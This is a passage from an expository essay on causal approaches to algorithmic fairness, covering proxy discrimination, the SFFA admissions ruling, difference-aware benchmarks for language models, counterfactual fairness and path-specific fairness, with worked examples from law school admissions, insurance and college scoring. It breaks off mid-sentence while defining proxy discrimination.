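Some auditors test for substitution by fitting a model twice, with and without race, and checking whether the feature matters less once race is included. The insurer would pass this test, because the coefficient on the taste for red cars rises from 0.8 to 1. The insurer would also fall outside the definition of proxy discrimination used by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, which covers only features that are useful because of their link to the protected attribute. A taste for red cars would predict accidents even if it had nothing to do with race. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the definition with an insurer that can't ask about the gene for Huntington's disease and instead asks about membership of a patient support group. The gene raises medical costs, and membership predicts those costs only because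 it reveals the gene.

So the insurer overcharges one race by using a feature that isn't a proxy for race under a leading definition. Whether this matters depends on what is wrong with proxies. Tschantz finds that some writers object to firms doing indirectly what they may not do directly, so the reason for using a feature is crucial. Others object that proxies bring about the outcomes the law was meant to prevent, whatever the firm's reason for using them.

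Correlation with a protected attribute is too broad a test of whether a feature is a proxy for it. Tschantz imagines a genetic test for the sickle-cell trait. The result is correlated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using a proxy for race. Requiring the protected attribute to cause the proxy is too narrow. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills might require every employee to help gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness to gather carts and low medical bills, so the employer is using one to select for the other even though neither causes the other.

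Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct. A researcher who tries to eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either choose an artificially narrow version of it or prohibit almost all classification. He still thinks the term is useful for naming a group of related worries.

Courts still have to decide which proxies to treat as the protected attribute itself. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU law treats some criteria as inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Using such a criterion counts as direct discrimination, which generally can't be justified. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. The rule didn't mention sex, but it put only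 men at a disadvantage relative to the other sex. Using a looser proxy, such as a postcode, usually falls under indirect discrimination, which a firm can justify by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means. European judges therefore treat a few indirect paths as equivalent to the direct one and require a justification for the others.

### Race and its effects in university admissions

The US Supreme Court (2023) came close to requiring unawareness in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had considered race as one of many factors in admissions. The majority held that race may never count against an applicant or operate as a stereotype. It reasoned that because places are limited, preferring some applicants penalizes others. It cited a lower court's finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted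 by 11.1 per cent.

However, the ruling doesn't require admissions officers to be unaware of race. The Harvard Crimson reported that Chief Justice Roberts allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, provided the discussion is tied to "a quality of character or unique ability" that the applicant would bring. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) notes that universities may not use the essays to bring back the programmes the Court struck down.

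An essay about race usually reveals the writer's race, so the distinction must depend on why the university gives credit. Suppose two applicants have shown equal courage, one in the face of racial abuse and the other during a long illness. An admissions officer who follows the ruling will give them equal credit. Race may then affect admission along the path race → experience → courage → admission, but not directly. This fits the equation for unawareness, because the essay is part of $X$. The limit on essays is stricter than the equation, because a university that rewarded essays for disclosing an applicant's race would satisfy $F(X, A) = F(X)$ and still violate the ruling. The Court has ruled out what Tschantz calls capacity-induced use.

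The majority defended the distinction by appeal to merit, quoting an earlier ruling that it demeans people to judge them by ancestry instead of by their "own merit and essential qualities". This explains why courage may count, but not why a university may still prefer applicants from rural areas, since growing up on a farm is no more an achievement than being black. The majority answered that treating people differently by skin colour is not like treating them differently because they come from a city or a suburb. That judgement is specific to race. The majority based it on the Constitution and American history, and it doesn't follow from a general principle about merit.

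The permitted path also works better for some applicants than for others. In a passage that the website Fair Harvard reproduces, the majority wrote that universities should look to "challenges bested, skills built, or lessons learned". Applicants who overcame discrimination can write about it, but those whose marks suffered because of it may have no such triumph to describe, and their marks still count.

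Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the state may use race-conscious means to pursue racial equality in a society that has never been colour-blind. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* makes the related criticism that Roberts wrote as if race had no bearing on admissions before affirmative action. The majority replied that a remedy for society's past discrimination would have no natural limit, because every disadvantaged group could bring a claim. The two sides disagreed about which paths a university is responsible for. The majority held it responsible for its own use of race, while the dissenters also wanted it to be free to counteract the earlier effects of race on applicants.

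It is less clear how far the ruling applies to the design of algorithms. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, published before the ruling, argues that many uses of race in building a model don't discriminate at all. A designer who notices that the training data contain too few black borrowers and collects more has considered race without favoring anyone because of it. The red car correction is legally riskier because the insurer must enter each driver's race when it sets the price.

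### When groups call for different answers

A language model may have to choose between people, but users also ask it about groups, and treating all groups alike can make its answers to those questions false. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. They classed 32 as assuming that any difference in how a model treats groups is a fault. They attribute the popularity of this assumption partly to convenience, since a researcher only has to swap one group's name for another's and see whether the answer changes.

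They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four of the benchmarks are *descriptive*, meaning that facts determine the answer. One, on American law, asks which an interviewee might be refused permission to wear in a shop that bans hats, a baseball cap or a hijab. The shop may refuse the cap, but the law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, which includes wearing a hijab. The other four are *normative*, meaning that the answer depends on values. One asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota or a white American.

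Let $a$ be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes between groups, and $w$ the number on which it distinguishes between groups that it should treat the same. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{a}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{a}{a + w}.$$

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. One that differentiates between groups in every case may do well on DiffAware but will do badly on CtxtAware. Guessing gives a score of one third on both.

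Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general test of knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. The team gave three of the larger models four standard instructions to avoid bias, which lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. A model's answer about an occupation would change from correctly stating that women were over-represented to stating that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

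*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation of how blindness can backfire inside a model. When the context was ambiguous, models trained to follow human values were less likely to represent race internally than models without that training. The trained models also showed more stereotyped word associations, perhaps because their safeguards didn't activate unless the model had represented race.

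Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, and that much of the material is specific to the United States. The legal benchmark also draws on only 66 scenarios, reworded to make 1,000 questions of each kind.

The descriptive results aren't evidence against unawareness as a rule for decisions. An employer can know that women are over-represented in nursing and still ignore sex when hiring a nurse. The legal questions even include exceptions to anti-discrimination law that a reader might think unjust, and they test only whether a model's answers match the law.

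The normative benchmarks do conflict with unawareness, but a low score on them may show disagreement rather than error. One includes a question on whether more effort should go into recruiting black management analysts, white ones or neither, and answers score well if they support affirmative action where a marginalised group is under-represented. Someone who agreed with the majority in *Students for Fair Admissions* might well answer "neither" every time. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and advise them to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average the scores.

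## Removing every effect of the attribute: counterfactual fairness

Fairness through unawareness removes only the direct path from the protected attribute to the decision. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, rules out the attribute's influence along every path. It requires that the decision about a person be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different and everything it causes had changed accordingly.

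As before, $A$ is the protected attribute and $X$ the rest of a person's record. Let $U$ be the unobserved factors, and let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction or decision a person would receive if we set the attribute to $a'$, kept $U$ the same and let the change run through the structural equations to all the attribute's descendants. For a person with $X = x$ and $A = a$, the definition requires that

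$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

whatever the result $y$ and the alternative value $a'$. Both sides are conditional on the same record because both concern the same person. The left side gives the chance of each result for her as she is, and the right side gives the chance she would have had as a member of the other group.

The definition therefore compares a woman with the man she would have been, not with a man with the same exam score. If discrimination lowers women's scores, she would have scored higher as a man. It also isn't enough for the average decision to stay the same when everyone's attribute changes. Kusner and colleagues point out that an algorithm could meet that condition and still discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, because the two effects would cancel out.

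### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the red car example, a driver's taste for red cars is the sum of race and aggressiveness, $X = A + U$. Suppose a driver has $A = 1$ and $X = 1.5$.

1. *Abduction* infers the unobserved factors from the record. Here $U = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5$.
2. *Action* changes the attribute, to $A = 0$.
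3. *Prediction* works through the equations again with the same $U$, which gives $X = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$.

The insurer that ignores race and predicts $0.8X - 0.4$ would give this driver 0.8 as she is and 0 if she were of the other race, so it fails the test. The insurer that predicts $X - A$ would give her 0.5 in both cases, so it passes.

Real records seldom determine $U$ exactly. For example, a student's exam score may reflect knowledge, luck and a bad night's sleep. Abduction therefore usually produces a probability distribution over $U$, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

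Designers can build a counterfactually fair predictor by computing it only from variables that are not descendants of $A$ (Kusner and colleagues, Lemma 1). Changing $A$ doesn't change these variables, so it doesn't change anything computed from them. They include the unobserved factors, because the model assumes that no observed variable causes them. Some predictors that use descendants of $A$ are also counterfactually fair, such as the insurer's prediction $X - A$.

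How a designer finds enough non-descendants depends on how much they are willing to assume. At Level 1, they use only recorded variables that the attribute doesn't influence, and for race or sex there may be few or none. At Level 2, they assume there are unobserved causes and state how these combine with the attribute to produce the recorded variables. At Level 3, they assume that each recorded variable is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and an error term that doesn't, and they use the error terms as inputs.

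At Level 2, Kusner and colleagues' algorithm draws many plausible values of $U$ for each person in the training data, given that person's record, including their protected attribute. It then trains a predictor on those values and on any recorded non-descendants of the attribute. For a new applicant, it averages the predictions over plausible values of their own $U$. The attribute helps to estimate $U$ but is never a direct input to the predictor.

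### No path is admissible by default

Suppose a bank could predict exactly which applicants would default on a loan. If the protected attribute influences default by any route, lending decisions based on these forecasts would still violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine that employment depends on people's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. A qualified applicant from the disfavoured group may be denied a job because of prejudice and then default. Although the forecast is correct and the causal path runs through the applicant's real repayment behaviour, the bank is not allowed to use the forecast under counterfactual fairness, because it carries over the effects of "a world that punishes individuals in a way that is out of their control".

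Counterfactual fairness also excludes effects that pass through real skill. If teachers encourage boys more than girls in mathematics, and the boys become better at it, an engineering firm cannot count the part of their skill that came from the extra encouragement. The definition amounts to what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, which allows no resolving variables. Kusner and colleagues also sketch a path-dependent version that allows exceptions.

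One argument for such a strict rule is that nobody chooses their race or sex, so nobody should lose out because of its effects. But nobody chooses their natural talents or inherited illnesses either, and the rule lets a decision depend on those as long as the protected attribute didn't cause them. Anyone who defends the rule therefore has to explain why protected attributes differ from other kinds of bad luck.

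The rule can also be costly. Kusner and colleagues accept that banks may think it unfair to lend at rates that don't match borrowers' chances of repayment. They hope that lending to more women, for example, will lead to more successful women-owned businesses and gradually weaken the prejudice that holds those businesses back.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, points out that a borrower whose customers are prejudiced still faces a higher risk of failure after the bank approves the loan, and will be left with the debt. Silva wants institutions to share that risk, for instance through government funds or tax incentives for lenders. He also suggests that a lender could first use an ordinary forecast to reject extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by their counterfactually fair scores. The first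 step would let the protected attribute affect decisions again, so the procedure as a whole would not be counterfactually fair. This suggests that even a defender of the definition may not want to follow it when the risk is very high.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues also used the Law School Admission Council's survey of 21,790 law students at 163 schools to test their own method. They believed that race and sex had affected the students' entrance exam scores (LSAT), their earlier grade-point averages (GPA) and the first-year grades to be predicted. This left no recorded variable to use as a predictor, which ruled out Level 1.

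For Level 2, they assumed that a student's unobserved *knowledge*, $K$, affects all three results. Their equation for earlier grades was, in simplified notation,

$$\text{GPA} = b + wK + rR + sS + \text{error},$$

where $R$ is race, $S$ is sex, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data. The equations for the exam score and first-year grades combined knowledge, race and sex in a similar way. $K$ followed the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for students of every race and both sexes. For Level 3, the team predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone and used what was left over, the residuals, to predict first-year grades.

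| Predictor | What it used | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of exam score and earlier grades | 0.918 |

RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures the typical size of a prediction's mistake. The two fair predictors had errors 6 and 5 per cent larger than the full one, so fairness reduced accuracy as measured against actual first-year grades, which the team considered biased. In their simulations, changing a student's sex hardly altered even the unfair predictions, because the estimated link between sex and the two earlier results was weak.

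The word "knowledge" suggests the factual claim that law students of different races know the same amount on average and that their results differ for other reasons. This could be true if, for example, the exam underestimates what black students know, but it is false if worse schools have left some students knowing less.

The fit of the model can't show which is right. Suppose that race does affect knowledge, so that real knowledge is $K^* = K + dR$. Putting $K^*$ into the equation for earlier grades gives

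$$wK^* + rR = wK + (r + wd)R,$$

which has the same form as before with a different number in front of $R$. The same substitution works for the exam score and the first-year grades, so the model fits equally well whatever the value of $d$. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally untestable in this way.

The definition permits the use of $K$ in either case. If race affects knowledge, real knowledge is a descendant of race, and the definition allows only the part that race didn't cause. The name "knowledge" then no longer fits $K$. A law school that selected by $K$ would rank applicants by how much they know compared with others of the same race and sex.

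Two people could therefore support the same predictor for different reasons. One thinks that the exam mismeasures black students' knowledge, and would give up the correction if the exam turned out to be accurate. The other thinks that the exam is accurate but that applicants shouldn't be disadvantaged by the schools they were sent to. The first person's reason is mainly a factual claim about the exam, but better evidence wouldn't change the second person's normative commitment about who should bear the burden of bad schooling.

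The assumption about knowledge also has to hold among the students surveyed, all of whom had already got into law school. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Anyone who gets as far as applying to law school despite such a disability is probably exceptional, so a model that assumes disabled and other applicants have equal average ability will probably underestimate the disabled applicants.

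Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does account for such candidates. If a disabled and a non-disabled applicant have the same score, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without the disability, so a sensible predictor ranks that applicant at least as high as the other. This is right if the modeller knows how much the disability lowers a given person's score. A modeller who estimates the effect from applicants alone will tend to underestimate it, because the students whose disabilities held them back most never applied.

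### A world that ought to exist

Bothmann and colleagues judge decisions against a *fictitious, normatively desired world* (FiND world), in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, directly or through other variables. One example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Ethnicity can raise a defendant's measured risk through racial profiling and higher rates of re-arrest. If a society decides to take responsibility for these effects itself, judges should use the risk the defendant would have had in the FiND world.

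In Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual, a black defendant becomes white in a society that still treats white people better. In the FiND world, the defendant instead remains black, but being black no longer affects schooling, policing or the risk of re-arrest. Bothmann and colleagues therefore don't have to say what it would mean for the same person to have been of another race.

Nobody has data from the FiND world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by *warping* the real data. In their example, a non-white defendant whose number of prior offences is at the 5th percentile among non-white people of the same age is given the number at the 5th percentile among white people of that age. The designer adjusts every other descendant of ethnicity in a similar way, then trains and uses the model on the adjusted data. Because the adjusted variables no longer carry the effects of ethnicity,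 the predictions are counterfactually fair by Lemma 1. Bothmann and colleagues also require a fair model to predict each person's outcome in the ideal world accurately. Without this requirement, a model could decide by coin toss, which is counterfactually fair, as Silva points out, but treats dangerous and harmless defendants alike.

If the comparison world is an ideal, a low error on real outcomes doesn't show that a model is right. A model that predicts actual re-arrests perfectly would be wrong about the FiND world if racial profiling caused some of those re-arrests. Researchers can still check parts of the adjustment, such as how much profiling raises re-arrest rates, but they can't observe the outcomes the model is supposed to predict.

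We must also specify the ideal in more detail than "ethnicity has no effect". Suppose non-white defendants have longer records on average. We could imagine a world where both groups have the distribution of offences now found among white people, or one where both have the present average of the two groups. Ethnicity makes no difference in either world, but a court that detains everyone above a fixed level of risk would detain fewer people in the first. The choice between them depends on our answer to a factual question (what would have happened without discrimination?) or a moral one (how ought people to be treated now?).

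Bothmann and colleagues remove all paths because, they argue, several laws demand equal treatment of people who differ only in a protected attribute. They add that methods which remove only some paths don't reflect many current laws. Their argument seems too strong for European law, which lets firms justify some indirect discrimination, as Weerts and colleagues explained.

### Does the definition reduce to equal decision rates?

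Demographic parity, or equal decision rates, is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness because it needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are nearly the same.

They first try to show that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Under counterfactual fairness, the predictions for group $a$ would have had the same distribution if its members had all belonged to group $a'$. If the unobserved factors have the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of predictions that members of $a'$ actually receive. The two groups therefore receive each prediction at the same rate.

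The argument depends on the unobserved factors being independent of the protected attribute. Rosenblatt and Witter infer this because nothing in the model causes the unobserved factors and, in every causal model they know of, nothing causes the protected attribute. Silva replies that the protected attribute can have causes. A predictor may use variables that come before the attribute and are associated with it, and parity can then fail. For example, the lender who decides by the race of an applicant's mother satisfies counterfactual fairness but may approve black and white applicants at very different rates.

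Rosenblatt and Witter also argue in the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness. They take any predictor that satisfies parity, define the unobserved factor as that predictor's output, and let the new predictor repeat it. Parity makes the output independent of the attribute. In the resulting causal model, changing the attribute does not change the unobserved factor, so the decision stays the same.

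A college could admit the better half of its male applicants and the worse half of its female applicants. Because it admits both sexes at the same rate, Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would turn its policy into a counterfactually fair one, with "whatever got you admitted" as the unobserved factor. Silva objects that they have mistaken a mathematical quantity for a real cause. Renaming the decision doesn't change the fact that a strong female applicant whom the college rejected would have been admitted as a man.

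Silva also gives a counterexample in which the decisions are less obviously silly. In a simple version, test scores have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the predictor equals the score, so parity holds. Let $X_0$ be the score a person would get as a member of group 0 and $X_1$ the score the same person would get as a member of group 1. Suppose both are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. People in group 0 who scored 2 would have scored $2\rho$ on average in group 1. If $\rho = 0.5$, that average is 1, so the prediction changes with the attribute. The two scores are equal for everyone only if $\rho = 1$. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so we can't estimate $\rho$ from the scores.

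Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor which satisfies parity can fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already fixed, but their result assumes that the designer may choose the model afterwards. The second half of their equivalence is therefore uninteresting as a claim about fairness, because we can't learn what would really have happened to anyone from a causal model that fits any policy with equal rates.

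The first half matters more, and Silva accepts it for the basic version of the definition when the attribute has no causes and the predictor uses only the unobserved factors. Most applications to sex, and many to race, meet these conditions. Rosenblatt and Witter note that a survey of the field faults demographic parity, but not counterfactual fairness, for ignoring real differences between groups. Under these conditions, the complaint applies equally to both. Counterfactual fairness also restricts which members of each group may benefit, and that restriction is only as reliable as the causal model.

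They think the unobserved factors are fair to use because people can control them, unlike race or sex. The mathematics doesn't support this, because a childhood illness can be unobserved and independent of race, just as hard work can.

Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school experiment. They compared the methods with a simple rule that converts a student's standing within their own group to the same standing among all students. The rule had an error of 0.919, against 0.936 for their version of the predictor based on knowledge. Unlike that predictor, the rule never changes the order of students within a group, which they think makes decisions more transparent. The predictor based on residuals failed a test of parity, and they concluded that a method can appear counterfactually fair without using factors that are independent of race and sex. Silva counters that a wrong causal model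 is not evidence against the definition. The failure doesn't refute the definition, but it is a reason for caution about relying on residuals to make real decisions.

### Methods that assume less

Recent methods try to make the causal model less demanding. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) present a neural network that doesn't need the user to supply a causal graph. They generated training data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models, in each of which a binary protected attribute with no causes of its own influenced some of the other variables. They then cut every arrow leaving the attribute, generated the outcomes again, and trained the network to predict these new outcomes from the original data. In effect, the network learns to predict outcomes in a world like Bothmann and colleagues' ideal one.

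On the law school data, FairPFN's predictions changed by less than 0.01 on average when race changed, and they were about as accurate as an ordinary model's. Robertson and colleagues still had to assume a causal graph to measure this change. The method does not remove the attribute's effects when another variable in the data causes the attribute.

FairPFN users don't have to draw the graph, but they still face moral decisions, including which attribute to protect. When Robertson and colleagues chose race, sex was more strongly linked to the predictions than in an ordinary model. The training also treats every path from the protected attribute as unfair. Robertson and colleagues mention removing only some paths as a future extension. In medicine, for example, a doctor may want to discard the effects of male-centred research but keep biological differences in symptoms. They defend their general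 approach because it fits European and American discrimination law, but accept that these traditions don't represent the whole world.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that make a series of decisions about the same person. An earlier method assumed that unobserved factors add to a patient's measurements. Zhang and colleagues assume only that each measurement depends on a single unobserved factor and always rises with it. A patient who reports more pain than 80 per cent of comparable patients in their own group would then also report more than 80 per cent in the other group. This assumption is weaker than the earlier one, but in Silva's counterexample it would force $\rho$ to be 1, even though the scores couldn't reveal the value of $\rho$.

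They applied the method to records of 207 patients in a study of opioid misuse. Each week a program chose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. With the new method, changing a patient's ethnicity changed the decision 10 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when the program left ethnicity out and 46 per cent when it used ethnicity. For sex, leaving the attribute out did slightly better, at 6 per cent compared with 9 per cent for the new method. The team used its own procedure to estimate the counterfactuals behind these rates.

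Zhang and colleagues list sex, education, age and ethnicity as "potential sensitive attributes", but they don't justify any of the four in their main text. Their model assumes that no recorded variable causes the protected attribute. This is doubtful for education, since age and ethnicity can both affect how much schooling a person gets.

The choice of attribute matters because their method removes every effect of the attribute they name. They cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons, so a program that uses the reports without adjustment may give them too little help. Correcting for ethnicity could then direct calls to people who need them. But if older patients report more pain because they are in more pain, the same correction for age would discount a real need. The method treats both differences alike, and nobody has asked the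 program's designers to judge whether the path from age to pain should affect who gets a call from a counsellor.

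## Sorting paths into fair and unfair: path-specific fairness

*Path-specific fairness* requires that the protected attribute not affect the decision along paths labelled unfair, and allows any effect along the others. Designers can therefore treat the path from age to pain differently from the path from ethnicity to pain, and can also separate two paths that start from the same attribute. To apply the technique, the designer draws a causal graph, labels each path from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair, calculates how much of the attribute's effect travels along the unfair paths, and builds a decision rule without that effect. The last two steps are mathematical and cannot begin until the paths are labelled.

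### Discrimination as a direct effect

The simplest labelling treats the direct path as unfair and every other path as fair. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, found this labelling in American employment law. He quotes a federal appeals court's ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996) that a discrimination case depends on how the employer would have acted if the employee's race (or sex, age or religion) had been different "and everything else had been the same". On Pearl's reading, a sex discrimination case concerns the direct effect of sex on hiring, not its effect through applicants' qualifications. An employer who hires few women because few have the right degree therefore has a defence, but an employer who rejects a woman and would have hired a man with the same degree does not.

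A woman who had been a man might also have had a different degree, so we have to specify what "everything else" means. Pearl keeps the other variables at the values they take under the applicant's actual sex. We suppose that the applicant is a man when the employer decides but was a woman throughout her schooling and earlier career. Pearl calls the resulting difference in the employer's decision the *natural* direct effect. For the *controlled* direct effect, the researcher instead sets the mediator to the same value for everyone, for example by asking how the employer would treat men and women if they all had engineering degrees.

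Natural and controlled direct effects can differ a great deal. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug helps him only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it does nothing if we keep his aspirin at its present level of zero. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if we give him aspirin whether or not he takes the drug, because the drug then works.

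Indirect effects are harder to isolate because the direct arrow contains no variable that a researcher could hold fixed. Pearl's solution is to leave the attribute unchanged and give the mediator the value it would have had if the attribute had been different. In the hiring case, this shows how many men an employer would hire if men had women's qualifications. A legislator could use this estimate to predict the hiring gap that would remain if employers could not learn an applicant's sex.

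Pearl then extends the idea to any set of paths. To find the effect along the chosen paths, we feed the changed values into the structural equations along the arrows on those paths, and the original values along all other arrows. The formula works for any set of paths, so the user has to choose which ones to include.

This approach assumes that we can change a person's race in the employer's eyes without changing anything else about them. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the objection that Pearl's reading treats race as skin colour alone, when race is a social construction. Phenomenal World (2019) makes a related criticism of path-specific methods: the analyst still switches race between white and black at the top of a diagram, then keeps the effects "deemed 'fair'". If the objection is right, the problem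 arises when the designer draws the graph, before anyone labels a path. The methods below all take the graph as given.

### Removing the unfair effect

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A college wants a program that scores applicants as its staff used to. Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, $M$ a grade given by a schoolteacher, $L$ the number of advanced courses the applicant took, and $Y$ the score:

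$$M = 10 - 2A + U_M, \qquad L = 1 - A + 0.5M + U_L, \qquad Y = M + 2L - A.$$

Teachers marked girls down by two points. Girls chose one fewer advanced course than boys with the same grade, and pupils of both sexes took fewer courses after a poor grade. College staff also took a point off women's scores. The designer decides that girls' own choice of courses is a fair influence and that the teachers' marking and the staff's deduction are unfair.

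In a linear model like this, the effect along a path is the product of the numbers on its arrows.

| Path | Effect on a woman's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → score | −1 | Unfair |
| Sex → grade → score | −2 × 1 = −2 | Unfair |
| Sex → grade → courses → score | −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2 | Unfair |
| Sex → courses → score | −1 × 2 = −2 | Fair |

Being a woman lowers the score by 7 points, of which 5 are unfair. If the designer had thought that girls chose fewer courses because someone had discouraged them, all 7 would be unfair, even though the equations would be the same.

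*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a graph of the same shape to compare ways of removing the unfair part. Chiappa and Gillam stipulate which paths are unfair before calculating anything. In one of the methods they discuss, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser estimate the equations from data while keeping the unfair effect within a small range. An applicant's grade and courses still carry the effect of the teachers' marking, so the program averages over the values she might have had instead of using her own. In our example it would give every woman the same score, because the college records nothing else about her. If the college also recorded age, which sex doesn't influence, women of different ages could get different scores. According to Chiappa and Gillam, Nabi and Shpitser regard losing the information in an applicant's own grade and courses as an inherent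 limitation of path-specific fairness. Chiappa and Gillam disagree.

Another method, from Kilbertus and colleagues, cancels the influence of a proxy. Suppose the designer labels the teacher's grade a proxy. An extra point on the grade leads a pupil to take half a course more, which adds 1 to the score. If the designer drops the one-point deduction for women and gives the grade a weight of −1, the grade's direct effect on the score cancels its effect through courses. The score becomes $2L - M$, which equals $2 - 2A + 2U_L$. The teachers' bias no longer affects anyone's score, but a pupil who earned a good grade gets no credit for it. Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards everything the college could learn from the grade.

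They prefer to correct each applicant's record. Take a woman with a grade of 8 and five advanced courses, whom the old staff would have given $8 + 10 - 1 = 17$. The equations imply that $U_M = 0$ and $U_L = 1$. The program removes the effect of sex on her grade, raising it to 10, and calculates that she would have taken six courses with that grade. It also drops the staff's deduction, so her score is $10 + 12 = 22$. A man with the same unobserved factors would have had a grade of 10, taken seven courses and scored 24. The remaining difference of 2 points is the effect along the fair path.

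The correction follows the same three steps as an ordinary counterfactual, except that it changes the attribute only on the arrows where the unfairness starts. It keeps what is distinctive about each applicant. It also relies more heavily on the equations, because any error in the estimate of the teachers' bias directly affects every woman's score. When the relationships in the data aren't linear, Chiappa and Gillam estimate the unobserved factors with neural networks.

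Kusner and colleagues define *path-dependent* counterfactual fairness but leave the choice of method open. Their definition compares the actual decision with the one a person would have received if the protected attribute had been different but every variable not on an unfair path had kept its actual value. In the Berkeley case, this means keeping the department the same and changing only the applicant's sex as the committee sees it. The unfair paths are those the modeller has "postulated".

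This definition holds whole variables fixed and can't separate two arrows that enter the same variable. In the college example, the number of courses lies on both a fair path and an unfair path that runs through the grade. Taken literally, the definition doesn't allow the program to hold the number of courses fixed, so all 7 points must be removed, including the 2 that the designer considered fair.

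The choice of labels can also determine whether we can calculate the unfair effect. Suppose the designer decides that the college may use the teacher's grade, biased or not, but that it is unfair for a poor grade to discourage girls from advanced courses. The only unfair path is then sex → grade → courses → score. To measure its effect, we would have to know what happens to a girl who has a boy's grade when she chooses her courses and her own grade when the college reads her file, but no pupil is ever in that position. Pearl notes that data can't in general determine an effect of this shape, even when nothing unrecorded influences two of the variables. The table gives −2 for this path only because we assumed linear equations. A designer who labelled every path through the grade unfair wouldn't have this problem.

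### Labelling variables instead of paths

Judging every path may take a lot of work. If the attribute affects ten mediators, and each mediator affects the decision and every later mediator, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths. Kilbertus and colleagues call this path-by-path judgement "tedious in practice" and label variables instead. They label resolving variables under the skeptic default and proxies under the benevolent default.

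Under the skeptic viewpoint, a decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if at least one path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Under the benevolent viewpoint, it shows *potential proxy discrimination* if at least one path from the protected attribute to the decision passes through a proxy.

An admissions program uses applicants' choice of department and the sport they play. Some applicants went to single-sex schools, and an applicant's school affects which department they apply to. The modeller labels department a resolving variable and school a proxy, because a girls' school reveals an applicant's sex, but has not considered how to label sport.

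| Path | Skeptic | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → department → admission | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Sex → sport → admission | Discriminatory | Acceptable |
| Sex → school → department → admission | Acceptable | Discriminatory |

The disagreement about sport comes from the default for unlabelled variables. If a modeller forgets to label a variable, the skeptic default loses useful information when the variable is harmless, and the benevolent default allows discrimination when it is harmful.

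The disagreement about school would remain even if the modeller had labelled everything. Suppose that girls' schools didn't teach physics, so their pupils couldn't apply to the physics department. A skeptic who has accepted department choice has to accept it regardless of what caused that choice. Someone who takes the benevolent view traces the influence back to the school and objects. The skeptic viewpoint is therefore not always the stricter of the two, despite its name.

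The benevolent rule seems not to cover a direct arrow from sex to admission, because the arrow has no variable on it to label. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing the attribute itself from the signs of it that a program receives, such as a name or a photograph. A box marked "female" on a form is such a sign, so the modeller can label it a proxy.

They call the discrimination "potential" because a proxy's influences can cancel, as the grade's did in the college example. For a test that allows for cancelling, they imagine setting the proxy $P$ to different values by intervention. The prediction $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if
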